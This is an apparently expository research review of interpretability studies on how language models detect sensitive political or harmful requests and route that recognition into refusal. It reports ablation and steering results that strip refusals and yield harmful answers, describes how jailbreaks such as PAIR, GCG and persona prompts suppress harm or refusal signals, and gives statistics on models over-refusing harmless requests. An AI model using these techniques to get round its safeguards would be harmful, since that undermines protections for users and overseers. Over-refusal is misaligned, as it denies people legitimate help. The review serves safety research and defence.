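Most of the work on Qwen3-8B uses questions about Chinese politics instead of dangerous requests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) explains why. When asked about Tiananmen Square in Chinese, one model produced party propaganda, another gave the facts, a third made things up and a fourth deflected. Probes showed that all four models represented the question as sensitive, so the difference must arise in a step between recognising the subject and writing the reply, which Frank calls routing.

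Probes separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls perfectly at every layer, but they separated food from technology just as accurately. They could even fit randomly shuffled labels, because 48 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable. In a stricter test, Frank trained each probe on five political subjects and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was 94–100% in eight models, so these models seem to represent political sensitivity in general.

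For the search, Frank paired 120 sensitive questions, eight on each of 15 subjects, with controls of the same form. The control for "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is the same question about the Berlin Wall. A second set pairs 120 harmful requests with harmless ones.

The political set has a drawback for studying refusal, because the unaltered Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions. It refused all eight about Tiananmen Square and one about Falun Gong, and answered the others factually, evasively or with a slant toward the government's view. Refusal can disappear even as censorship increases. On a set of 24 questions, the refusal rate was 4% in Qwen2.5, 33% in Qwen3 and 0% in Qwen3.5, while a judge model's score for slanted answers rose from 2.62 to the maximum of 5. The chain in Qwen3-8B may therefore control political answers more broadly, with refusal as one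 outcome.

### Three rankings of the same heads

L17H17 ranks very differently in each of the three steps of Frank's search. It was far down the list by direct attribution, because heads in the last eight layers dominate that ranking.

The second step is a form of ablation. For each head, Frank took the part of its output along a direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, and subtracted five times that part. This reverses the signal and makes it larger, so a value of 1 becomes −4. Layers 22–23 contained 13 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. L22H7 ranked first, with an effect of 8.8% of the baseline, and L17H17 ranked sixth, with 1.8%.

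The third step, interchange, is patching between the two prompts of a pair. Frank first recorded the model's answer to the control question, then measured how surprising that answer would be under different conditions:

gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

necessity = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s; h ← c)

sufficiency = ℓ(c; h ← s) − ℓ(c)

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, *s* is the sensitive prompt and *c* is the control prompt. h ← c means that head *h* takes its activation from the control prompt. Dividing the average necessity or sufficiency by the average gap gives a percentage.

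Suppose the control answer has a surprise of 1.0 after the control question and 3.0 after the sensitive question, a gap of 2.0. If giving one head its control activation during the sensitive run lowers the surprise from 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1, or 5% of the gap. If giving the head its sensitive activation during the control run raises the surprise from 1.0 to 1.04, its sufficiency is 0.04, or 2% of the gap.

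Frank labels a head a trigger if it passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency, and an amplifier if it passes only the necessity test. L17H17 had the best combined score, with a necessity of 1.1% and a sufficiency of 0.3%. L22H7 had a necessity of 0.8%. The result for L17H17 is very unlikely to be noise, because when Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, no head's combined score reached the observed value.

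However, Frank tested only the ten highest-ranked heads from the second step, because interchange needs several runs per head for every pair. L17H17 came first among those ten, but a better trigger could be among the other 1,142 heads.

The rule for telling triggers from amplifiers is also doubtful, because an amplifier in a simple chain should pass both tests, like the late head in the earlier example with two detectors. An amplifier with low sufficiency may need support from other heads, but the score doesn't show where it sits in the chain.

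The choice of answer is also a problem, because even a model that censors nothing would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with facts about the Berlin Wall. A head that merely passes on the name of the place could therefore appear both necessary and sufficient for refusal. L17H17's attention is some evidence that it does more than this. It attends mostly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts, but mostly to punctuation on the controls, even though they also name a place or person. Comparing a refusal with a factual answer to the same question would be a cleaner test.

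### How a small signal can have a large effect

A trigger head, like head B in the earlier toy model, can add very little to the output directly and still matter if later heads depend on it. Frank compares the trigger to a thermostat, which produces no heat but controls the equipment that does.

In Qwen3-8B, the trigger and amplifiers together account for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output. Most of that contribution comes from heads in layers 30–35. Among heads up to layer 17, L17H17 has the second-largest output along the sensitivity direction. Its output stays the same, but it drops in the ranking as later heads add larger ones.

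Frank set the trigger's output to zero and measured the direct contributions of selected later heads to see how strongly they depend on the trigger. The table counts only changes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Trigger removed | Later heads measured | Contribution fell | Contribution rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17H17 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13H7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
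| Gemma-2-2B | L13H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In Qwen3-8B, removing the trigger, L17H17, reduced the five amplifiers' contributions by 5–26%, so they keep most of their output without it. On 20 of the pairs, Frank compared this with removing random heads, using ten at similar depths. Removing the trigger reduced the later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for a random head and 7.7% for the random head with the largest effect. The trigger clearly matters more than a typical head, but that is a weak test because L17H17 had already been through two rounds of selection. Comparing it with the other nine heads from the interchange test would have been stricter.

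The absolute changes are very small. In Qwen3-8B, the direct contributions of five heads fall by a total of 0.060 logits, while that of the sixth, L22H6, rises by 0.018. The net decrease of 0.042 would change the odds between a refusal word and an answer word by about 4%. The heads could also have larger, indirect effects through later layers. But Frank's knockout test in Qwen3-8B stops at layer 23, so it doesn't show that the amplifiers drive the heads in layers 30–35 that contribute most to the output.

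The other two models fit the chain less well. In Phi-4-mini, removing the trigger increased the contribution of L16H13, the head that Frank identifies as the main amplifier, by 4.5%, so that head doesn't rely on the trigger. In Gemma-2-2B, the contribution of a head in layer 12 fell slightly, although the trigger is in layer 13 and can't influence an earlier layer. Removing a head changes the final rescaling step, which can slightly alter every measured contribution. The contributions of two later heads in Gemma fell by about five and nine times as much, so rescaling alone probably doesn't explain those drops.

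### Whether the replies change

These measurements all concern activations or the probability of a fixed answer. Frank also altered groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and had people label the model's replies to harmful requests without telling them which heads had changed. Two raters agreed on 194 of the 198 replies, and a third decided the other four.

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
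|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The trigger, L13H7 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Altering the trigger head alone had almost no effect on refusal. Altering ten heads across several layers stopped most refusals, which fits the redundancy in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In Gemma-2-2B, altering all the selected groups of heads together only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. An automatic check scored those replies, but a change this small makes a hidden effect unlikely.

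The word "trigger" therefore overstates what L13H7 does on its own, since it can influence later heads but the model still refuses without it. Frank doesn't report an equivalent test of replies for L17H17 in Qwen3-8B, but the head's 1.1% necessity gives little reason to expect that altering it alone would stop many refusals.

### Turning the signal up and down

The strength of the signal in the residual stream has a much clearer effect on replies. Frank computed the difference between average activations on sensitive and control questions at the detection layer, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Three judge models classified 2,400 replies from Qwen3-8B.

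On the eight Tiananmen questions, subtracting more and more of this direction steadily lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 0%. The judges classified many replies at intermediate strengths as evasive and those at high strengths as factual. On harmful requests, the same operation made Phi-4-mini give answers that the judges labelled harmful. The model evidently could still answer, but the refusal signal had kept it from doing so.

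Adding the direction made Qwen3-8B refuse some control questions, but the strength needed depended on the subject. At the highest strength, the model refused 75% of the controls for questions about Xinjiang and internal Communist Party politics, and half of those for the Great Firewall. It refused none of the controls for Hong Kong or Falun Gong, and gave slanted answers instead.

The evidence is weaker for intermediate stages than for the overall trend. Each point for a single subject rests on eight prompts, and Frank compared the judges' labels with people's only on whether a reply was a refusal. The judges tended to miss refusals. They labeled 57.9% of Phi-4-mini's replies as refusals, but correcting for the errors found in the human check raised the estimate to 69.7%.

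This experiment doesn't test L17H17 either, because the change enters the residual stream and reaches every later head and MLP layer. Stronger signals produce more refusals, as steering with the refusal direction does, but one or more of those later components could be responsible.

### Other models and larger models

Frank ran the three-step search on nine more models without testing whether the candidate trigger affects later heads. For each model, the table gives the candidate from the interchange step, its necessity, and the head with the largest effect in the ablation step. The ablation effect is the reduction in the control answer's surprise per token.

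| Model | Candidate trigger | Necessity | Strongest head by ablation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | L13H2 | 8.4% | L13H2 | 1.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | L38H14 | 1.9% | L24H7 | 0.129 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | L13H7 | 3.4% | L13H7 | 1.422 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | L38H25 | 2.6% | L24H15 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L25H1 | 2.4% | L18H15 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | L79H11 | 1.3% | L77H5 | 0.016 |
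| Qwen3-8B | L17H17 | 1.1% | L22H7 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-32B | L56H3 | 3.2% | L56H3 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L27H1 | 3.0% | L23H15 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | L26H40 | 2.0% | L23H48 | 0.382 |
| Mistral-7B | L31H22 | 1.0% | L31H25 | 0.015 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | L19H23 | 4.7% | L19H23 | 0.110 |

The first eight rows form four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation. In each pair, the strongest single head has less effect in the larger model, by a factor of 58 in Qwen2.5, 17 in Phi-4, 8 in Gemma 2 and only 1.3 in Qwen3. Frank concludes that larger models spread routing over more heads. Necessity stays above 1% in the largest models, so Frank recommends interchange over ablation for finding these heads at scale.

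The remaining models make the effect of size less certain. The strongest head in Mistral-7B has about the same effect as the strongest in Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times as large. The strongest head in Llama-3.3-70B has nearly ten times the effect of the strongest in Llama-3.2-3B. Those two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not explain the whole difference, but the model family appears to matter at least as much as size. Necessity doesn't fall consistently with size either, and nearly triples from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B.

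The order of the heads is a more serious problem for the account. In Qwen3-8B, the trigger comes five layers before the strongest head by ablation, which is an amplifier, but none of the other eleven models has this order. In four of them, the same head is strongest in both tests, and in Mistral-7B the two heads are in the same layer. In the other six, including Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4, the supposed trigger comes after the strongest head by ablation.

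The candidates in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B can't be triggers because they are in the last layer, so there are no later heads for them to activate. A fourth candidate, L26H40 in Llama-3.3-70B, had slightly negative sufficiency, and Frank no longer describes it as having the pattern of a trigger. The screen picks the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency, so a head can be selected without scoring high on both.

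The candidates also depend on the prompts. With 16 prompt pairs, the search in Llama pointed to L13H18, near the middle of the model. With 120 pairs, it pointed to L27H1, in the last layer. L17H17 was more stable: Frank found it with 24 pairs and confirmed it on sets of 32 and 120. Frank describes the tests on the nine additional models as screens and doesn't claim that the heads found in them do the same job. The screens show that swapping a single head's activation has a measurable effect in many models, but they don't establish that those models share a chain of trigger and amplifiers.

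### Requests that the trigger doesn't respond to

A trigger in the middle layers can respond only to information that earlier layers have worked out. Frank tested this with requests whose meaning was disguised. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the signal that marks a request as sensitive dropped by 66–88%. Swapping the trigger's activation had 70% less effect than usual in Qwen3-8B and about 99% less in the other two. The models mostly treated the requests as puzzles and didn't refuse.

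The signal partly recovered in later layers, after the trigger had produced its output for that position. Frank at first interpreted this as recognition that came too late to cause a refusal, but left the question open in the revised paper because the late signal could reflect the request's unusual form instead of its meaning. Yin and colleagues did find recognition without refusal under other attacks in two Llama models.

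Restoring the normal activation of L13H7, the trigger head in Phi-4-mini, brought back refusals on 58 of 120 disguised requests, according to an automatic check, compared with none before. So L13H7 can apparently help start a refusal, even though the model hardly needs it to refuse ordinary harmful requests. This is what we would expect if any one of several detectors is enough to trigger a refusal. The same repair restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even when applied to ten heads. That result is not very informative, because the automatic check found only nine refusals among the undisguised political questions.

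### Testing groups of detection heads

Single heads may be too small a unit for this kind of test. In Frank's data, swapping ten heads across five layers of one model had 3.3 times the effect of swapping the trigger alone. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested the same order of events with groups of heads in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Chu and colleagues wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, which was harmful in one prompt and harmless in the other. Detection heads were those whose attention from the last token shifted most toward the harmful word. Refusal heads were those whose output during the reply pointed most strongly along the refusal direction. The researchers then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts in a pair and measured how much the refusal heads contributed to refusal.

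In five of the models, replacing the detection heads' output on harmful prompts with their output on harmless ones closed 19.5–34.6% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The reverse swap, which put their output on harmful prompts into harmless ones, closed 39.4–70.6%. These percentages aren't comparable with Frank's 1.1%, which measures the probability of an answer, but they are better evidence that later heads depend on earlier ones. The larger effect of the reverse swap also fits redundancy, since adding a harm signal is easier than removing every copy of it.

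Llama-3-8B was the exception, with effects of 0.7% and 18.2%. Yet doubling the output of its detection heads raised the share of safe replies to GCG jailbreak prompts from 72% to 97%. In that model, the detection heads seem to affect the reply mostly through components other than the refusal heads. The same doubling raised the share from 53% to 91% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 6% to 8% in Guanaco-7B.

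The detection heads respond most strongly to harmful requests, not just to difficulty or alarming language. In Qwen3-4B, their average contribution to the refusal direction was 0.276 on harmful requests, 0.082 on harmless requests that sound dangerous and 0.019 on maths problems. But strengthening all the components Chu and colleagues had identified also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points in five of the six models.

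Attention heads are only part of the path from recognition to refusal. Chu and colleagues found that removing selected MLP neurons reduced the refusal heads' contribution more than removing detection heads did. Frank found a similar difference in Qwen3-8B. On the same internal measure, swapping the output of the most influential MLP layers had an effect of 5.2–8.7, compared with about 2 for L17H17.

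## How late MLP layers turn recognised harm into refusal

In experiments by Chu and colleagues and by Frank, MLP layers affected refusal more than attention heads did. An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, so it has to work on information that attention has already brought to the end of the prompt. Attention may therefore recognise the harm, and MLP layers may turn that recognition into words of refusal. Testing this requires separate measures of recognition and refusal.

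A model may answer a harmful request because it didn't recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm but didn't act on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates don't show which failure occurred, although the two need opposite remedies. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognises it but still answers needs a repair to the step that turns recognition into refusal.

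### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token after it. They used four groups of requests, made up of harmful and harmless requests that the model either refused or accepted. The harmful requests it mistakenly accepted and the harmless ones it mistakenly refused are the informative groups, because in them the model's response doesn't match the request's harmfulness.

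Activations at the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the refused harmful ones than to the harmless ones. Activations at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful requests were closer to accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later position might still represent harmfulness, if the model misjudged the requests it handled wrongly.

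Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Their conference slides report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

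They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The slides also give the opposite case, a request to make a bomb, where adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The direction therefore seems to promote "No" whatever the request. If so, the unchanged answer about the cake is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. The experiment does show that the two directions have different effects.

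Requests may group by harmfulness simply because harmful and harmless ones tend to end in different tokens, which would separate them even if the model didn't recognise harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the same position in 75 trained models. In 71 of them, the last token of the request explained how strongly a prompt registered along the direction. A difference in last tokens can't easily explain why adding the direction turns "No" into "Certainly", however.

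Other experiments show that a model can recognise harm without refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo, an open model, and refusals on one set of requests fell from 25% to 0%. Probes for moral content remained perfectly accurate, and the model's score on 48 moral scenarios changed by only 0.02. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports six cases in which skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, although probes could already detect harmful intent in intermediate layers.

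The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions seems to grow with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and differed most in layers 20–28. Among successful jailbreak prompts, those that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harm signal, those that hid the request in code suppressed both, and PAIR prompts suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Since the PAIR prompts also succeeded, a refusal signal at the end of the prompt does not guarantee a refusal. He and colleagues similarly found that PAIR left the main refusal head in Llama-2-7B fully active.

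### Measuring what a layer writes

Weng and colleagues measured recognition and refusal separately for every attention and MLP layer. For recognition, they trained a linear probe on each layer's output to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. They used 100 pairs of prompts with similar sentence structure, 70 for training and 30 for testing.

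For refusal, they defined a refusal evidence score (RES) for any state *h* of the residual stream:

RES(h) = ln Σ exp z_r(h) − ln Σ exp z_c(h)

The first sum is over eight refusal tokens *r*, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", and the second is over eight compliance tokens *c*, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Each z is the logit the token would get if the model stopped at *h* and applied its final rescaling and output matrix. RES is the log-odds of the refusal list against the compliance list.

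The refusal writing score (RWS) of a layer is the change in RES when the layer adds its output:

RWS = RES(after) − RES(before)

ΔRWS = average RWS on harmful prompts − average RWS on harmless prompts

Suppose each list has only two tokens, and one MLP layer changes the logits as follows.

| Prompt | Residual stream | "Sorry" | "cannot" | "Sure" | "Here" | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Before the MLP layer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
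| Harmful | After | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Before the MLP layer | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Harmless | After | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |

On the harmful prompt, ln(e⁴ + e³) = 4.31 and ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31, so RES rises from 0 to 2 and RWS is 2. On the harmless prompt, RWS is 0.5. The layer pushes toward refusal on both prompts, but only the difference between the two RWS values, a ΔRWS of 1.5, measures its response to harm.

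A layer can have a positive ΔRWS without writing refusal. A layer that did nothing on the harmful prompt and pushed the harmless one toward "Sure" by 1.5 would get the same score. MLP layer 22 in Llama-2-7B favours affirmation on harmless prompts, so it could count as a refusal writer by this measure.

Each layer starts from the state the previous one left, so the RWS values of all layers add up exactly to the change in RES from the bottom of the stack to the top. Direct attribution gives an exact sum only if the final rescaling is treated as a constant, which RWS doesn't require. But RWS is also biased toward late layers, because it measures only what the output matrix can already translate into the listed words.

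### What post-training changes

Weng and colleagues applied these measures to 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 36 models, probes detected harmfulness more accurately from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, averaged over layers. The gap was largest in early layers. Adding an early attention layer's output to the residual stream made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, while adding an MLP layer's output made almost no difference. The MLP outputs carried information about harm, but the residual stream apparently contained it already.

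Post-training, the training that turns a base model into an instruct model, strengthened refusal writing but did not systematically improve recognition. Summed over layers, ΔRWS rose in all 18 pairs for the MLP layers and in 12 pairs for the attention layers. In every instruct model, the MLP total was higher than the attention total.

Some layers have negative ΔRWS and cancel part of what other layers contribute. The negative MLP contributions were 0.78 times as large as the positive ones in base models and 0.32 times as large in instruct models. For attention layers, the ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so attention still contributed more against refusal than for it.

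A layer with large outputs might change the score for any list of words. To check this, Weng and colleagues made 16 pairs of control lists of the same size. Eight used random tokens, and eight used tokens whose columns in the output matrix were similar in length to those of the original words. They divided each model's positive writing for the real lists by its median for the control lists. The ratio rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 in instruct models for MLP layers, and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention layers.

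The ratio for MLP layers shows that the increase is larger for refusal tokens than for random tokens. Random tokens are a weak control, though, because chat training probably strengthens many words that can begin a reply. Comparing refusal tokens with other common openings would better test whether the increase is specific to refusal.

The final quarter of the network also supplied a larger share of positive MLP writing in instruct models (a median of 64%) than in base models (a median of 23%). If every layer wrote equally, the share would be about 25%, so this writing was not concentrated in the late layers of base models.

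However, in this comparison the instruct models received the request in their chat templates, while the base models received only the request. Weng and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text without a template.

| Model | Total MLP writing, base → instruct | Share from final quarter, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
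| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Total MLP writing increased in all six pairs, so that growth is a robust effect of post-training. The late share increased in only two pairs. The jump from 23% to 64% seems to depend partly on the chat template, so it describes how instruct models behave in normal use rather than a fixed change in which layers do the writing.

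### Restoring MLP outputs after altering attention

These scores describe an ordinary run, so they can't show that MLP layers respond to the harm detected by attention layers. To test this, Weng and colleagues intervened at the last prompt token. They first replaced the outputs of a few attention layers with those from the matched prompt, for example putting harmful activations into a harmless run, and measured how much the final RES changed. They then repeated the replacement but reset selected later MLP layers to their outputs from the unaltered run. If the attention layers change RES through those MLP layers, the reset should remove the effect.

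The next table shows how much of the effect disappeared, based on 100 prompt pairs. As a control, the researchers also reset the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers above the altered attention layers.

| Model | Attention outputs moved from → to | Selected MLP layers reset | Random MLP layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful → harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful → harmless | 65% | 30% |
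| Qwen3-8B | Harmless → harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Harmful → harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Harmless → harmful | 87% | 84% |

In these three models, most of attention's effect on the final score passed through MLP layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting those layers removed only 19% and 11% of the effect. The choice of layers mattered a lot in Qwen3-8B but very little in Gemma, where resetting almost any later MLP layers gave a similar result. In Llama, three of the five random layers were also among the selected ones, which makes its two figures look more alike.

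Weng and colleagues also compared resetting MLP layers with resetting attention layers at the same depths, using 50 new pairs. Resetting MLP layers removed 27% of the effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen and 83% in Gemma. Resetting attention layers increased the effect by 15% in Llama and 35% in Qwen, and removed 19% of it in Gemma. Part of this difference is probably due to the design, because the researchers altered only the last position, and later attention layers at that position draw largely on earlier tokens, which had not changed.

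The selection rule picked the earliest sustained writing after recognition, so none of the selected MLP layers were in the final quarter of the network. They were layers 14–18 of 32 in Llama, 21–23 of 36 in Qwen and 32–35 of 48 in Gemma. The random set in Qwen was layers 32, 33 and 35, near the top, and resetting those removed less than half as much as resetting the selected layers. Resetting an earlier layer also changes the input to every layer above it, which gives earlier layers an advantage. Still, the causal evidence is strongest for MLP layers somewhat past the middle, while the largest writing scores are near the output. The top layers may mostly translate into words a signal that lower MLP layers have already strengthened.

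The replies changed too. Each cell gives three counts out of 100: in the unaltered run, after altering attention, and after also resetting the MLP layers.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |

Causing refusals was easier than preventing them, as it was in Chu and colleagues' experiments. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B reasoned before answering, altering attention at the start of the answer changed at most two replies in 100. By then the models had already written their reasoning, which later tokens could still attend to.

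### Refusal at the start of the answer

Weng and colleagues followed both signals through the output of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that reason before they answer. Probes could detect harmfulness at every sampled point, though less accurately in the middle of the reasoning. MLP refusal writing stayed low a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median total of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. It reached 13.9 at the same point with reasoning switched off, so the jump doesn't depend on the model reasoning first.

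Weng and colleagues interpret this as the model still recognising harm but delaying writing its refusal. But the refusal writing score can't show when the model decided to refuse, because "Sorry" and "Sure" are unlikely words in the middle of an argument. A model could write in its reasoning that the request is illegal and that it should decline, and the score might hardly move.

The timing does fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. They explain this with a simple factorisation. The probability of a harmful reply is

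P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can bring it to zero by making the first token impossible, even if the rest would certainly follow once that token appeared. Ordinary training data does little to change the later tokens' probabilities. People who write example replies rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that further training could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that under its assumptions the training signal stays concentrated on early tokens.

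Chua and colleagues also measured the harm signal after those tokens, in replies to successful jailbreaks, at the token where the signals peaked for each type of prompt. It was strong for the persona and PAIR prompts and weaker for the code prompts. PAIR had suppressed the signal in the prompt, so the signal apparently returned as the model wrote the harmful text. A model can therefore represent its own reply as harmful and continue writing it.

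Training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal, along with ordinary replies to harmless requests. The fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 42–57% to 3–5% when they started replies with 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text. The success rate of the GCG attack on AdvBench fell from 66% to 19%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

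Later methods use different techniques to affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and made suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment before it decides. Training then changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision.

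Chua and colleagues instead trained models to produce both the harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful requests, in the prompt and in the reply. This reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They describe the method as coupling the signals, but its main formula penalises weakness in each signal separately, and the training also includes explicit refusals. The result therefore doesn't show that linking the two signals caused the improvement.

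### What a fixed list of words can miss

RES treats refusal as a choice between two short lists of words, and both lists contain ambiguous ones. "I" can also open a helpful reply, and "To" can begin an explanation of why the model won't answer. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) suggests how much a narrow measure can miss. It labelled 11,000 replies from Llama-3.2-3B and found that "I can't" opened about 88% of refusals, but the probability of that opening separated refusals from other replies with an AUC of only 0.764. The labels also distinguished refusals that redirect the user, decline only part of the request or correct its premise, none of which need to start with an apology.

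Weng and colleagues repeated their main tests in three models with other token lists. One list had only "I" on the refusal side, following Arditi and colleagues. Two more came from each model's own replies to separate prompts, and used the three or eight tokens that best distinguished refusals from answers within the first eight tokens of a reply. With every list, total MLP writing was higher in the instruct model than in its base version. It also exceeded attention writing in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token list, where the score was 7.7 for attention and 7.2 for MLP layers.

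The list in the exception includes "instructions", "request" and "illegal", which describe the request or the reason for refusing, and attention may contribute more to such words than to "Sorry". Measurements with any of the lists cover only the start of a reply, so they could miss a refusal that begins politely and declines in its second sentence.

A different measurement also places the words of refusal late in the network. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. In all 17, "Sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. The paper cautions that this does not show where the model decides to refuse.

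A model can also use a word of refusal without refusing. Zhao and colleagues counted "No" as a refusal token in the question about harm, even though a model that says "No" there has answered the question. They suggest that the refusal direction may promote words that express refusal rather than a decision to decline. The same interpretation could apply to what late MLP layers write.

### Internal signs of over-refusal

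When a model refuses a harmless request, it may have mistaken the request for a harmful one, or it may have started a refusal despite recognising that the request was harmless. Zhao and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, because at the last token of the request, models represented refused harmless requests more like harmless requests than harmful ones. Weng and colleagues tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The prompts that models refused had stronger recognition signals than the ones they answered, and stronger refusal writing on average, but their recognition signals were weaker than those of harmful requests. The two findings are compatible if the harm signal rises on these prompts without reaching its level on harmful requests.

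*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied refusals of ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making a toxic gas. In Llama-3.1-8B, the over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The over-refusal direction also varied between tasks. The activations of wrongly refused prompts stayed close to those of answered prompts from the same task and did not cluster with those of refused harmful requests.

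This makes over-refusal hard to correct with a single direction. When Maskey and colleagues removed the general refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and over-refusals fell less. Adjusting activations separately for each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more correct refusals. The results cover one model, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. A probe could separate the two kinds of refusal from the first layer, which probably reflects differences in wording.

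### Using both signals before the reply

Weng and colleagues' Sentinel system measures harm recognition and refusal writing before the model produces its first word. The perception score P averages the standardised probe readings from selected attention layers, and the decision score D averages RWS over selected MLP layers. Both scores are low for ordinary requests and high for plain harmful requests.

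Jailbreaks differ in their P and D values. In the three models that Weng and colleagues plotted, ReNeLLM prompts had the lowest P, fairly low D and the highest success rate, so the models seemed not to recognise the disguised requests as harmful. PAIR and AutoDAN prompts had higher P, but their D was still low. GCG prompts had D close to that of plain harmful requests, and they succeeded less often.

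Sentinel uses a classifier that takes these signals from each selected layer and predicts one of four outcomes: a successful jailbreak, a correct refusal, an over-refusal or a normal answer. Based on the prediction, Sentinel adds a reminder to the prompt about safety, helpfulness or both, or adds none. Weng and colleagues tested it on eight models, using jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, harmless requests that the model had refused, and ordinary requests that it had answered.

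| Method | Jailbreak success | Over-refusal | Refusal of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96% | 89% | 0% |
| Helpfulness reminder on every prompt | 68% | 60% | 0% |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 30% | 85% | 3% |
| Sentinel, P only | 40% | 74% | 0% |
| Sentinel, D only | 37% | 67% | 0% |
| Sentinel, P and D | 35% | 56% | 0% |

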